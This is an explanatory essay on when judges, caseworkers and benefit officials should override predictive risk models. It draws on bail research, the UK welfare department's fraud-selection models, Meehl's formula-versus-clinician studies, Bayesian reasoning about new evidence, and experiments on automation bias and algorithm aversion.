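# When public officials should override a predictive model

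## What an override is and where in a decision it happens

Many decisions by public bodies rest on a forecast. A judge setting bail must estimate whether a defendant will come back to court, and a benefits office must guess which of its millions of claims contain a mistake. Courts, child protection agencies and employment services now often use a predictive model, a statistical or machine-learning rule that uses recorded data about a case to estimate how likely an outcome is. Usually a person, such as a judge, caseworker, loan officer or inspector, still makes the final decision. That person is the official, and an override is a final decision that differs from the action the model's output recommends.

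People disagree about whether, and how often, officials should override a model. An official may know something important that isn't in the database, but may also be tired, prejudiced, or inconsistent from one day to the next, which is partly why agencies adopted models. Whether an override makes sense depends a good deal on where in the process the official makes it.

### One case from file to outcome

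In this invented example, police arrest Aaron, a 22-year-old, for stealing a car. A clerk pulls up his record, and the model uses it to give him five points: two because he is under 23, two because he missed a court hearing last year, and one because he has another charge pending. Of the earlier defendants with five points whom judges released before trial, 34% missed a hearing or were arrested again, so Aaron's risk score is 34%. Real tools can be nearly this simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, describes the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American tool with nine factors. The factors' weights seem to come from a logistic regression (a standard way of fitting probabilities to data), with the results rounded to whole numbers.

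A score of 34% doesn't tell anyone what to do. Someone has to pick a cutoff, and Aaron's city has picked 30%: at or above it the recommendation is to detain, below it to release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this choice as a normative one, since a lower cutoff catches more people who would have caused no trouble and a higher one misses more who will. It is even possible to read the values off the number. Let $p$ be the risk score, $L$ the harm when a released defendant fails, and $C$ the harm of detaining someone who would have been fine. On this simple accounting detention does less expected harm than release when $pL > (1-p)C$, which puts the cutoff at

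$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+L}$$

A 30% cutoff therefore implies that one failure is about 2.3 times as bad as one needless detention. A city that considered a failure 1.5 times as bad would set its cutoff at 40%, and Aaron would get a recommendation of release on the same facts.

In Aaron's actual city, the model recommends detention. The judge has the same file, but Aaron's employer is also in the courtroom and promises to drive him to every hearing. The judge releases him. The employer's presence and promise are private information, meaning facts available to the official but not to the model, whether or not they help prediction.

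Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the difference between the two forecasts in symbols. The model's prediction is $\hat{Y}_M = f(X)$, where $X$ is the recorded data. The judge's is $\hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $U$ stands for case-specific facts missing from the record and $\varepsilon$ for noise, meaning cues with little or no bearing on the outcome, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Noise makes decisions on like cases vary for no relevant reason, as when a judge releases Aaron at ten in the morning but would have detained his double at four. The judge receives $U$ and $\varepsilon$ together and may find it hard to tell them apart. For example, the employer's promise might predict attendance, or it might just be vivid.

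Aaron turns up to every hearing. This is weak evidence that the judge assessed him better than the score did, because the score already gave him a 66% chance of a trouble-free release. If she had detained him, nobody would have learned whether he would have come back. Researchers call this missing information the selective labels problem, and it makes overrides much harder to evaluate than they look.

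Her decision was a lenient override, meaning it was less restrictive for the person concerned than the recommendation. In a harsh override, the judge detains someone despite a recommendation to release them. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied decisions that judges in one US city made between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their paper. These percentages are shares of different groups, so they do not show that lenient overrides outnumbered harsh ones. If 900 of every 1,000 defendants had a recommendation of release, there would be 108 harsh overrides and 54 lenient ones.

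### Three arrangements

Aaron's judge received a recommendation and could reject it. Public bodies also use models in two other ways, and in each, "override" means something different or has little meaning.

Sometimes the output takes effect without prior human review. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British welfare benefits, makes some of its decisions automatically, as the minister Andrew Western confirmed in a February 2026 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The department tells people when an automated decision may have affected them and how to ask for a human to review it. Such automation can use a fixed rule instead of a forecast. Legal duties of human review matter most in these cases, because a person can change the result only after it takes effect, and typically only for those who ask.

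The model may instead choose which cases an official sees, leaving the official free to decide each one. DWP does this with its Advances Model, which is used to detect fraud in requests for early payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the model learned from past fraudulent requests. It gives each new request a risk score, and requests above a threshold go to staff for review. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, dates the programme to 2021 and reports that it is still running. Staff can clear any request the model flags, but requests below the threshold do not reach them by this route, so they cannot override the model in those cases.

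### The Universal Credit review test

DWP is now testing selection by model on a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, which began in 2022 and in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims for fraud and error. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives a target of 5,930 full-time-equivalent reviewers, some from an outside contractor, and an aim of saving £13.6 billion by March 2030. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that algorithmic risk scoring played no part in choosing the claims, an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). But by late 2026 the department was testing a machine-learning model that helps to pick claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. DWP says that some of the model's criteria have to stay confidential, and promises that a member of staff will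 always decide the cases selected.

That promise covers less than it seems to. Imagine 100,000 claimants in two groups of equal size, with 10% of each group overpaid. A model selects 8,000 claims from group A and 2,000 from group B for review, and within each group it does no better than chance. Officials then decide every selected case correctly, finding 800 overpaid claimants in group A and 200 in group B. An overpaid claimant therefore has a 16% chance of having to pay money back in group A, against 4% in group B. The reviews also include 7,200 people in group A who were not overpaid, against 1,800 in group B. The model's selection created these disparities before officials opened any files, so an auditor who checked only the final decisions would find nothing wrong.

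Earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and non-UK claimants, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited by IBTimes UK. While the new model's criteria stay confidential, outsiders cannot check whether it does the same.

A review also burdens the claimant even when the official finds no error, as is usually the case. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counts 1.15 million claims reviewed up to March 2025, and only 20% of reviews in the final year found the claim incorrect. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), which they describe as the first empirical study of the scheme. They raise significant questions about whether the process can stay fair as it grows.

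*DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (Disability News Service, 2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol who faced three reviews in little more than two years, although her GP had told DWP that she was a suicide risk. The first ended with DWP asking her to repay nearly £2,000. The second began less than three months later, but DWP is supposed to wait at least six. The article gives no sign that a model chose her claim, and a person could have made every one of these choices. After she had complained repeatedly, DWP told her that she would face no further reviews. This was a decision about selection, and it spared her the strain of another review, which a favourable finding at the end of one would not have done.

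The harm that selection does before an official makes a decision also depends on whether payments continue in the meantime. *Risky business*, an article by Stevens for the Child Poverty Action Group, describes claimants whose benefit DWP suspended for months after flagging them as a high fraud risk; one MP had heard from 29 such constituents. According to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, a senior official told MPs that DWP had since stopped routinely suspending claims flagged by its fraud model, after complaints from claimants and politicians. The change did not affect officials' power over the final decision, but it makes a large difference to claimants who need the money for rent.

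There is still a decent case for the model. DWP will review claims with or without one, and its existing targeting doesn't look impressive. The National Audit Office compares the 20% hit rate with 24% in a random sample of claims. DWP objects that the two figures are hard to compare, because the random exercise counts any error above 10p and the reviews look for larger sums. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show how much better the targeting was than random selection. A model that doubled the hit rate to 40% would find 200,000 wrong claims with 500,000 reviews instead of a million, and 300,000 people with correct claims would be reviewed instead of 800,000. The test could show such a gain or none. Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's top civil servant, has said that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

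However, public reporting still lags behind the use of models to select claims. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is compatible with the test, since a review is not a fraud investigation and a member of staff stands between the two, but the reply gave no figures on who gets selected. The National Audit Office counted one machine-learning model in use at DWP and four more in development or testing in October 2025, so the question will come up again.

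### Why officials have discretion

An agency could in principle let the model's output take effect in every case, without an official. The usual explanation of why frontline staff have so much discretion comes from *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky of police officers, teachers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and others who deal with the public in person. Lipsky argued that what these workers do in each case is effectively the policy, whatever the statutes contain.

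Part of his reasoning is that rules can't settle every case. Legislators write goals that are vague or conflict (help the needy, but don't pay anyone too much), and somebody has to decide what they require in practice. Cases also differ in ways that no drafter foresaw, and part of the work is noticing, for example, that a child flinches or a claimant plainly hasn't understood the form. Frontline workers also nearly always have more clients than they can attend to properly, so they ration their time, which is a kind of discretion nobody grants them. They develop routines, sort people into rough types, and put effort where they expect results.

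Lipsky's account gives reasons both for and against discretion, though it is sometimes read as a defence of it. The worker who notices the flinching child has also learned to judge people in ten seconds, and stereotypes influence such quick judgements.

### Correction or relapse

One reasonable expectation is that officials will correct the model's mistakes. The model uses only $X$, applies the same weights to everyone, and cannot account for the fact that a particular defendant was in hospital when he missed a hearing. On this view, an official who follows the recommendation in ordinary cases and overrides it when something important is missing from the record should do better than the model alone.

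On the other view, overrides bring back the errors that the model was meant to reduce. Officials made these decisions before, with all their private information, and agencies were unhappy enough with the results to look for help. An official who can depart from the recommendation at will can return to old habits, and will tend to do so when a case is vivid, whether or not the model is wrong. Both processes can occur in the same office, or in the same person at different times. Which one dominates is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a bail court and a tax office.

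Both views assume that an override is a competing forecast, but officials often override a model while accepting its forecast. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant because the alleged crime was grave may fully accept the score, so learning that he would have come to court doesn't show that she was wrong. Or she may accept the model's forecast and share the city's goal, but disagree about how much risk to tolerate. If she thinks one failure is as bad as 1.5 needless detentions, she will release Aaron even though she accepts that his risk is 34%.

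Angelova and her colleagues had to separate these motives because a judge can make the same override whether she applies a different risk threshold or assesses the defendant differently. For a single judge, the direction of the overrides can help distinguish them. If she agrees with every score but tolerates more risk than the cutoff allows, she will release some defendants whom the model marks for detention, but she will never detain one whom it marks for release. A judge who regularly overrides the model in both directions is either assessing risk differently or deciding on something other than risk.

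## How an override can make a decision more or less accurate

The standard example of a justified override comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book comparing simple formulas with clinicians' judgement, he imagined a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A statistical table gives him a 90% chance of going this Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. Recht (2025) returns to the example in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* because it seems to contradict Meehl's own thesis that formulas predict at least as well as experts.

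Legs rarely break, so records of past Fridays will contain few or no broken legs. A formula can't learn the effect of a broken leg from those records, but a person knows it without them. A broken leg in a plaster cast is also hard to misread, and it is extremely strong evidence that Glotz will stay in. To lower the probability that he goes out from 90% to 1%, a broken leg has to be almost 900 times as common on the Fridays when he stays in as on the Fridays when he goes out.

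Overriding a model more than twice as often as it errs has to lower accuracy. Suppose a model's recommendations are right in 800 of 1,000 cases, there are only two options, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An override is then right exactly when the recommendation was wrong, so at most 200 overrides can be right. An official who overrides 400 recommendations matches the model's accuracy only if she catches all 200 of its errors, and if she overrides more than 400, she is certain to do worse than the model.

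In practice, officials can make decisions less accurate even if they spot every "broken leg", a rare fact that the model ignores and that makes its prediction wrong. Suppose ten of the 1,000 cases contain a broken leg, and an official overrides the model in all ten. She also overrides it in 90 ordinary cases because of feelings unrelated to the outcome. The model is wrong in nearly a fifth of ordinary cases, so about 17 of those 90 overrides will be right and about 73 will be wrong. She will probably remember the broken legs best, but her 100 overrides together correct about 27 mistakes and add about 73.

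Meehl accepted that clinicians could notice things that no table contained. But he argued that when a clinician says a case is different, somebody should count how often she is right, and ignore her if the table still does better. Several studies have since done this kind of counting outside government. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. It also cites Abaluck and colleagues, who found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Finkelstein and colleagues found some evidence the other way, since doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

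### Formulas against clinicians

Meehl limited his thesis to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, and assumed that the clinician and the formula had the same information. In the earliest study he found, of parole in Illinois in the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 21 facts about each prisoner as 0 or 1 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

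Burgess also compared his sums with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. His predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86% of the time, against 85% for the first psychiatrist and 80% for the second. His predictions that a man would break it were right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. Neither psychiatrist matched him on both kinds of prediction. However, the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for every man.

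Later reviews found much the same pattern. Recht reports that Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 comparisons, in which the formula was clearly better in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) had 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured the formula, 38% were roughly tied and 10% favoured the clinician. Even the many ties are a poor result for the clinicians, given how highly trained they are and how simple the formulas are.

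Recht argues that the result is true almost by definition. Take everyone with the same recorded data, and let $q$ be the share of them for whom the outcome happens. Someone who forecasts $p$ for each of them has an average squared error of

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second part is the same for every forecaster, so the best possible forecast is $p=q$, the group's rate. A clinician with the same data can match that forecast but can't beat it, and she adds error whenever she gives two people in the group different forecasts. A formula that estimates $q$ well from past cases is therefore very hard to beat on average.

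But the proof depends on the clinician having no further information. Officials who override a model usually claim to have information it lacks, and if they are right, the proof doesn't apply to them. So the clinical studies are good evidence that people combine recorded facts badly, but much weaker evidence that they have nothing to add. The proof also requires the future to resemble the past. Recht warns that statistical rules become outdated, and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years. An official who knows that the town's main employer closed last month may have good reason to distrust a model built on older data.

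An official can also combine a model's score with her own judgement, which could in principle work better than either alone but on average doesn't seem to. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

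### Where the gains and losses come from

Most of the ways in which an override can help or hurt fit into one formula. Let $p$ be the model's risk score, $Y$ the outcome (1 if the feared event happens and 0 if it doesn't), and $d$ the amount by which the official moves the forecast up or down. Writing $E$ for the average over many cases, the official's squared error exceeds the model's by

$$E[d^2] - 2E[d(Y-p)]$$

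A negative total means she improved on the model. The first term is the penalty for changing the forecast at all. The second grows when she moves forecasts towards what then happens. Suppose she raises the forecast for a group of defendants from 20% to 30%. She improves on the model only if more than 25% of them go on to fail, because the actual rate must be closer to her forecast than to the model's.

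Useful private information makes the second term large. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for it at Georgia State University, where advisers used alerts from an algorithm to help students at risk of dropping out. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings and logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave. The researchers compared students who looked alike in the data and tested whether those who got a given kind of help later had different grades or a different chance of staying enrolled. They found a difference for five kinds of help, which made up about two-thirds of the advisers' actions. In their comments, the advisers mentioned students' money trouble, career plans and personal circumstances, information the algorithm didn't have.

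This is suggestive, but an association could also appear if the advisers gave help at random and the help worked. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that passing their test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, and that observational data alone can't identify expert targeting.

Some private information is true but has no connection with the outcome. Angelova and colleagues give the examples of a defendant's looks and whether the local football team won that week. If an official overrides the model because of such a fact, the second term is zero and only the loss from the first term remains. Bail judges differ greatly in how well they tell such facts from useful ones.

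Noise has the same effect, even when no particular fact misleads the official. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. A tired judge who is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient may have an overall release rate that looks perfect, but she still makes two mistakes if she detains a man who would have caused no trouble and releases one who goes on to miss his hearing.

An official may also override a model because she weighs the same facts differently. She might think, for instance, that being on parole signals more risk than the score reflects. Angelova and colleagues point out that this could in theory make decisions more or less accurate, because many pretrial models are deliberately crude. The one in their study adds up points and then groups totals of up to 73 into six bands, so two defendants in the same band can differ in ways that the judge could work out from the listed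 factors. In practice, though, judges had little accuracy to gain this way, since the crude scores predicted nearly as well as a far more sophisticated machine-learning model. The clinical studies, which tested how well people weigh recorded facts, also give little reason to expect an official to do better than the model.

Bias against a group is a shift in $d$ that consistently affects the same people. Suppose the scores are accurate, and a judge detains members of group B whose risk is 20% or higher but members of group A only if their risk is 40% or higher. She will detain people from B with a risk of 25% while releasing people from A with a risk of 35%. For every hundred such swaps, the number of people in jail stays the same, but ten more of those released fail. If the scores themselves are biased, perhaps because police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct,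 an official who discounts that group's scores may be correcting an error. But she would need to know the size of the error, not just have a general sense that the model is unfair.

Changing the cutoff affects accuracy differently, because the official still ranks cases exactly as the model does. A judge who releases everyone below 40% risk instead of 30% will see more failures, but no more than the model would produce at the same cutoff. For this reason, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the model at that judge's own release rate. A judge who differs from the model only in risk tolerance then performs the same as the model, and only a judge who ranks people differently can do better or worse.

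Officials may also override a model because they have a different goal. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of a missed hearing or a new arrest, so it's fair to evaluate them on the accuracy of their forecasts. It would be less fair to evaluate sentencing judges this way, since they may pursue other aims too, or a caseworker who gives a training place to the person who would gain most from it instead of the person at highest risk. Measuring accuracy can show how much such an override worsens the outcomes the model predicts, but not whether the other goal was worth it.

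### How strong a new fact has to be

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells an official when a new fact is strong enough to override a score. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The evidence comes in as a likelihood ratio: how often the fact appears in cases where the outcome happens, divided by how often it appears in cases where it doesn't. Multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio and the result is the new odds. If $p$ is the model's risk and $t$ the cutoff for action, an official should act against a low score only if the likelihood ratio, among cases that are alike in everything the score already counts, is at least

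$$\frac{t/(1-t)}{p/(1-p)}$$

For example, a caseworker might visit families with a score of 10%, meaning that an adult is seriously harming a child in one in ten of them. Her agency opens a full investigation at 25%. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% and 1 to 3 at 25%, so she needs a fact with a likelihood ratio of at least 3. In some homes, she notices that the child goes silent when a particular adult enters the room. If this happens in 60% of the families where there is harm and in 15% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 4. The new odds are 4 to 9, a risk of about 31%, so she should override the recommendation against a full investigation.

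Now suppose she's overworked, and on half her visits she can't tell whether the child went silent, so she effectively tosses a coin. She will record the sign in 55% of the families with harm (half of 60% plus half of 50%) and in 32.5% of the others. The ratio falls to about 1.7 and the risk after a recorded sign is only about 16%, so the same override now does more harm than good.

Suppose there are 2,000 such families, with harm in 200 of them. The 25% cutoff implies that missing a case of harm is three times as bad as a needless investigation. With careful readings, she overrides 390 times, finding 120 cases of harm and causing 270 needless investigations. Since each case found offsets three needless investigations, the net benefit equals avoiding 90 needless investigations. With the coin tosses, she overrides 695 times, finding 110 cases and causing 585 needless investigations, for a net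 harm equal to 255 needless investigations. The noise made her overrides worse and much more frequent, which is one reason to worry about an official who overrides often. If she knew which readings were guesses, she could ignore them, and the rest would be as good as before.

The evidence must be much stronger when the score is far from the cutoff. At a score of 2%, with the same cutoff of 25%, she would need a ratio above 16. A lenient override instead needs a ratio at or below the figure the formula gives. Aaron, the young man arrested for stealing a car, had a risk of 34% against a cutoff of 30%, so the figure is 0.83. His employer's promise to drive him to court justifies release if such promises are about 1.2 times as common among defendants who would cause no trouble as among those who would fail. This low bar is appropriate because a mistake about someone so close to the cutoff does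 little harm on average.

The judge should also ask how the promise reached her. Aaron's lawyer chose to bring the employer to court, and presumably left out any witness who would have hurt the case. Guo and Spiess call people naive if they take facts at face value and ignore why somebody selected those facts. In their simulation with data on about 1,500 American homes, an algorithm did better by showing a decision-maker up to ten chosen facts about each home than by showing all 43. The result shows that more true information can lead to worse decisions when people misread it, but it doesn't measure how judges behave, because the decision-makers were simulated and the algorithm had the full record to choose from.

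### Counting a fact twice

The ratio in the rule must come from cases that are alike in everything the score already counts, which is easy to forget. Suppose the caseworker's next family also has a score of 10%, and she sees in the file that somebody reported them to the agency two years ago. She knows that 60% of families with harm have a past referral, compared with 15% of the others, so she multiplies the odds by 4, gets a probability of 31%, and opens an investigation.

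But the model had already used the referral, which raised this family's score from about 2.7% to 10%. Families with the same recorded history all have a past referral, so the referral can't distinguish the ones with harm from the rest. Its likelihood ratio among these families is 1, and the risk is still 10%. By counting the referral twice, the caseworker has tripled the estimated risk. This mistake is easy to make when a report shows the score together with the facts behind it, as the report in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues does.

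Partial double counting is probably more common and harder to spot. Suppose the family's file also contains a worried letter from a teacher. Such letters may be strong evidence in the population as a whole, but many concern the same incident that led to the referral. If, among families with a referral, a letter appears in 50% of those with harm and 40% of the others, its ratio is only 1.25, and it raises the risk from 10% to about 12%. An official can rarely learn from experience how much a letter adds, because she sees the letters and the referrals together. The agency could estimate this by comparing families with the same score, with and without a letter.

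A model can include a fact but not its details. If the database records only that a referral took place, a caseworker who knows that it came from a vindictive former partner whose claims the police disproved has information the model lacks. She can reasonably use it to discount the referral.

### When the model reads the case notes

An official's advantage therefore depends on what information the model is given. Most of the models described so far use at most a few dozen structured facts, but much of what agencies know is in free text. South Australia's child protection department, for example, records each report of suspected harm as an unstructured narrative, and received 608,725 reports between 2018 and 2025, according to *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*. A model that could process these narratives might use the information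 about the vindictive partner, and the caseworker would lose part of her advantage. Recht notes that large language models, which can process ordinary prose, keep expanding the range of information that machines can read.

Early attempts to predict outcomes from case notes went badly. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) reports an experiment at an American agency in which researchers used risk assessment scores and the topics of case notes to train models to predict how families' cases would end. They concluded that the scores could not help predict the outcome, and that the notes were unsuitable for prediction because they contained caseworkers' differing and possibly biased views. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) had already warned against putting such notes into risk models, at a time when technology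 companies were starting to sell text-reading systems to agencies. The 2024 experiment used topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together. Current language models can extract far more from a page, but the notes would still contain the same caseworkers' opinions.

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency to test Llama 3.1 on about 6,000 notes from 100 cases. They chose a language model they could run locally to protect the families' data. The model had to classify each note by whether it was relevant to a goal in the family's service plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The researchers labelled the notes by hand and measured the model's agreement with their labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected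 by chance. Kappa was 0.60 for short cases, 0.40 for long ones and 0.47 for the longest. In the long cases, the model wrongly marked 47% of the irrelevant notes as relevant.

Some of the errors were mundane, such as failing to recognise a hospital's acronym or to connect "Form 1" with mental health. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a stronger model with a glossary would probably avoid many of these. Other errors look harder to fix. One plan said that the agency would engage the parents with a family mediator, but the caseworker ended up unwillingly mediating between them herself. The researchers had to ask colleagues at the agency whether this counted as progress on the goal, and the colleagues could see a case for either answer. Moon and colleagues tested how well the model tracked goals, not how well it predicted harm, so their results don't settle how well a model that reads text would forecast.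 They do suggest that such a model is least reliable in long and messy cases, where an official's own knowledge of the family may be most useful.

Newer kinds of models don't always predict better, either. *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (2026) compared several kinds on the health records of 4.3 million patients. Large language models were worse at predicting who would become homeless than smaller language models of an older design, although their performance varied less between racial groups. Even among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 12 to 14% became homeless within a year, depending on the model. A caseworker who learns that one of these patients has just received an eviction notice can therefore improve the prediction a great deal.

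A model that uses caseworkers' notes can also cause evidence to be counted twice. Suppose a caseworker takes a dislike to a father and writes that he was evasive, and the model raises the family's score because of her note. She takes the higher score as independent confirmation and then adds her suspicion to it, so the same impression counts twice. This can happen with good evidence too. After an agency switches to a model that uses the notes, a fact that justified an override last month may already be included in this month's score, and caseworkers won't know unless somebody tells them.

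## Why officials follow or reject a recommendation

Officials may follow a recommendation despite good evidence against it, or reject one without such evidence. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline public staff about how they use algorithmic tools. Most said they combined the tool's output with their own judgement. Fewer ignored the tool, and very few simply deferred to it. These accounts are useful but not conclusive, because someone who defers without noticing will sincerely say she used her own judgement. Experiments are a better test because the researchers control the advice and know the right answer.

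### Following bad advice

Automation bias means following a recommendation that the official could have seen was wrong. To detect it, researchers need to know what people would have done without the recommendation. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance but don't decide who gets it. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw suggestions presented as a chatbot's. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong, from none to 21.

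On easy questions, unaided caseworkers were right 75% of the time, but those who saw a wrong suggestion from the chatbot were right only about 30% of the time. Many of them would presumably have answered correctly without it. Only four easy questions came with a wrong suggestion, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. On hard questions, a chatbot that was always right raised their accuracy from 22% to 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying its answers.

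The suggestions raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 70%, but caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy. They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and poor chatbots.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that ASHAs, India's community health workers, were somewhat better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. On questions with clear answers, they followed 84.7% of the correct advice but still followed 58.7% of the incorrect advice.

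People may respond to advice from a machine much as they would to advice from a person. In two experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some thought the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants showed no automation bias in either experiment. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

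Whether reviewers catch a model's error depends a good deal on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. If officials are similar, human review will remove most of a model's obvious mistakes but miss most of the subtle ones.

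Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). One possible explanation is that the monitor and the model rely on the same misleading facts, so the monitor sees no reason to intervene when the model is wrong.

### Losing trust after a mistake

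People can also trust a model too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still does better than the available human. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this by letting some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before they chose between relying on it and relying on a person. Those who had seen it err were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

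A bail judge can easily mistake an expected failure for an error by the model. If she releases 200 defendants with a risk score of 10%, about 20 will miss a hearing or face a new arrest even if every score is accurate. She will hear about those 20, but she will never learn which of the people she detained on the model's recommendation would have attended their hearings and avoided arrest. Experience could therefore lead her to distrust recommendations to release but keep trusting recommendations to detain.

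Beck and colleagues tested how quickly workers lose trust in AI. The first three AI figures were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no detectable difference to how they handled the next seven. The workers may have judged each figure afresh, or their opinions about AI may have been too settled for three figures to change. Seeing three wrong numbers in a table is also much less shocking than learning that a released defendant has killed someone.

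Workers' existing attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven figures used to measure accuracy were wrong, which favoured workers inclined to reject figures. With a model that is right nine times in ten, the same scepticism could easily make people less accurate.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

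Officials may follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person it concerns, a pattern called selective adherence. The second experiment on teachers tested this by varying the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human made no significant difference.

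The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. They ran it soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud after using an algorithm to help select them. The civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination, or officials may behave differently from the public, and one experiment isn't enough to tell which.

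Judges in Kentucky overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to Lee and colleagues' account of work by the economist Alex Albright.

Selective adherence can make decisions unfair even if the model treats both groups alike. Suppose a model wrongly predicts poor performance for 20 of 100 good teachers in each of two groups. A head teacher corrects half of the mistakes about the majority group, because those predictions surprise her, but accepts every prediction about the minority. Her corrections leave 10 good teachers from the majority and 20 from the minority with bad ratings, a disparity that the model's predictions didn't have.

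In an experiment on hiring and lending, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one. The fair system led to less biased choices, but the participants' own biases still affected the results.

### Kentucky and the cost of a mistake

The explanations so far assume that officials want to be right but sometimes fail to see how. Officials may also care about what happens to them if they are wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky's bail law that makes it possible to see how this motive affects decisions.

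Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In 2011, the model was a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. After an arrest, a court employee phoned a judge and described the case, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. The employee could tell the judge the risk level but not the number of points.

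A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The risk points and levels stayed the same, so the law added advice without improving the forecast. A judge who disagreed only had to give the court employee a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk."

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law required police to stop arresting people for many minor offences, so she excluded those offences to keep the cases comparable. Before the change, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. Afterwards the rate rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to high-risk defendants, whose treatment barely changed.

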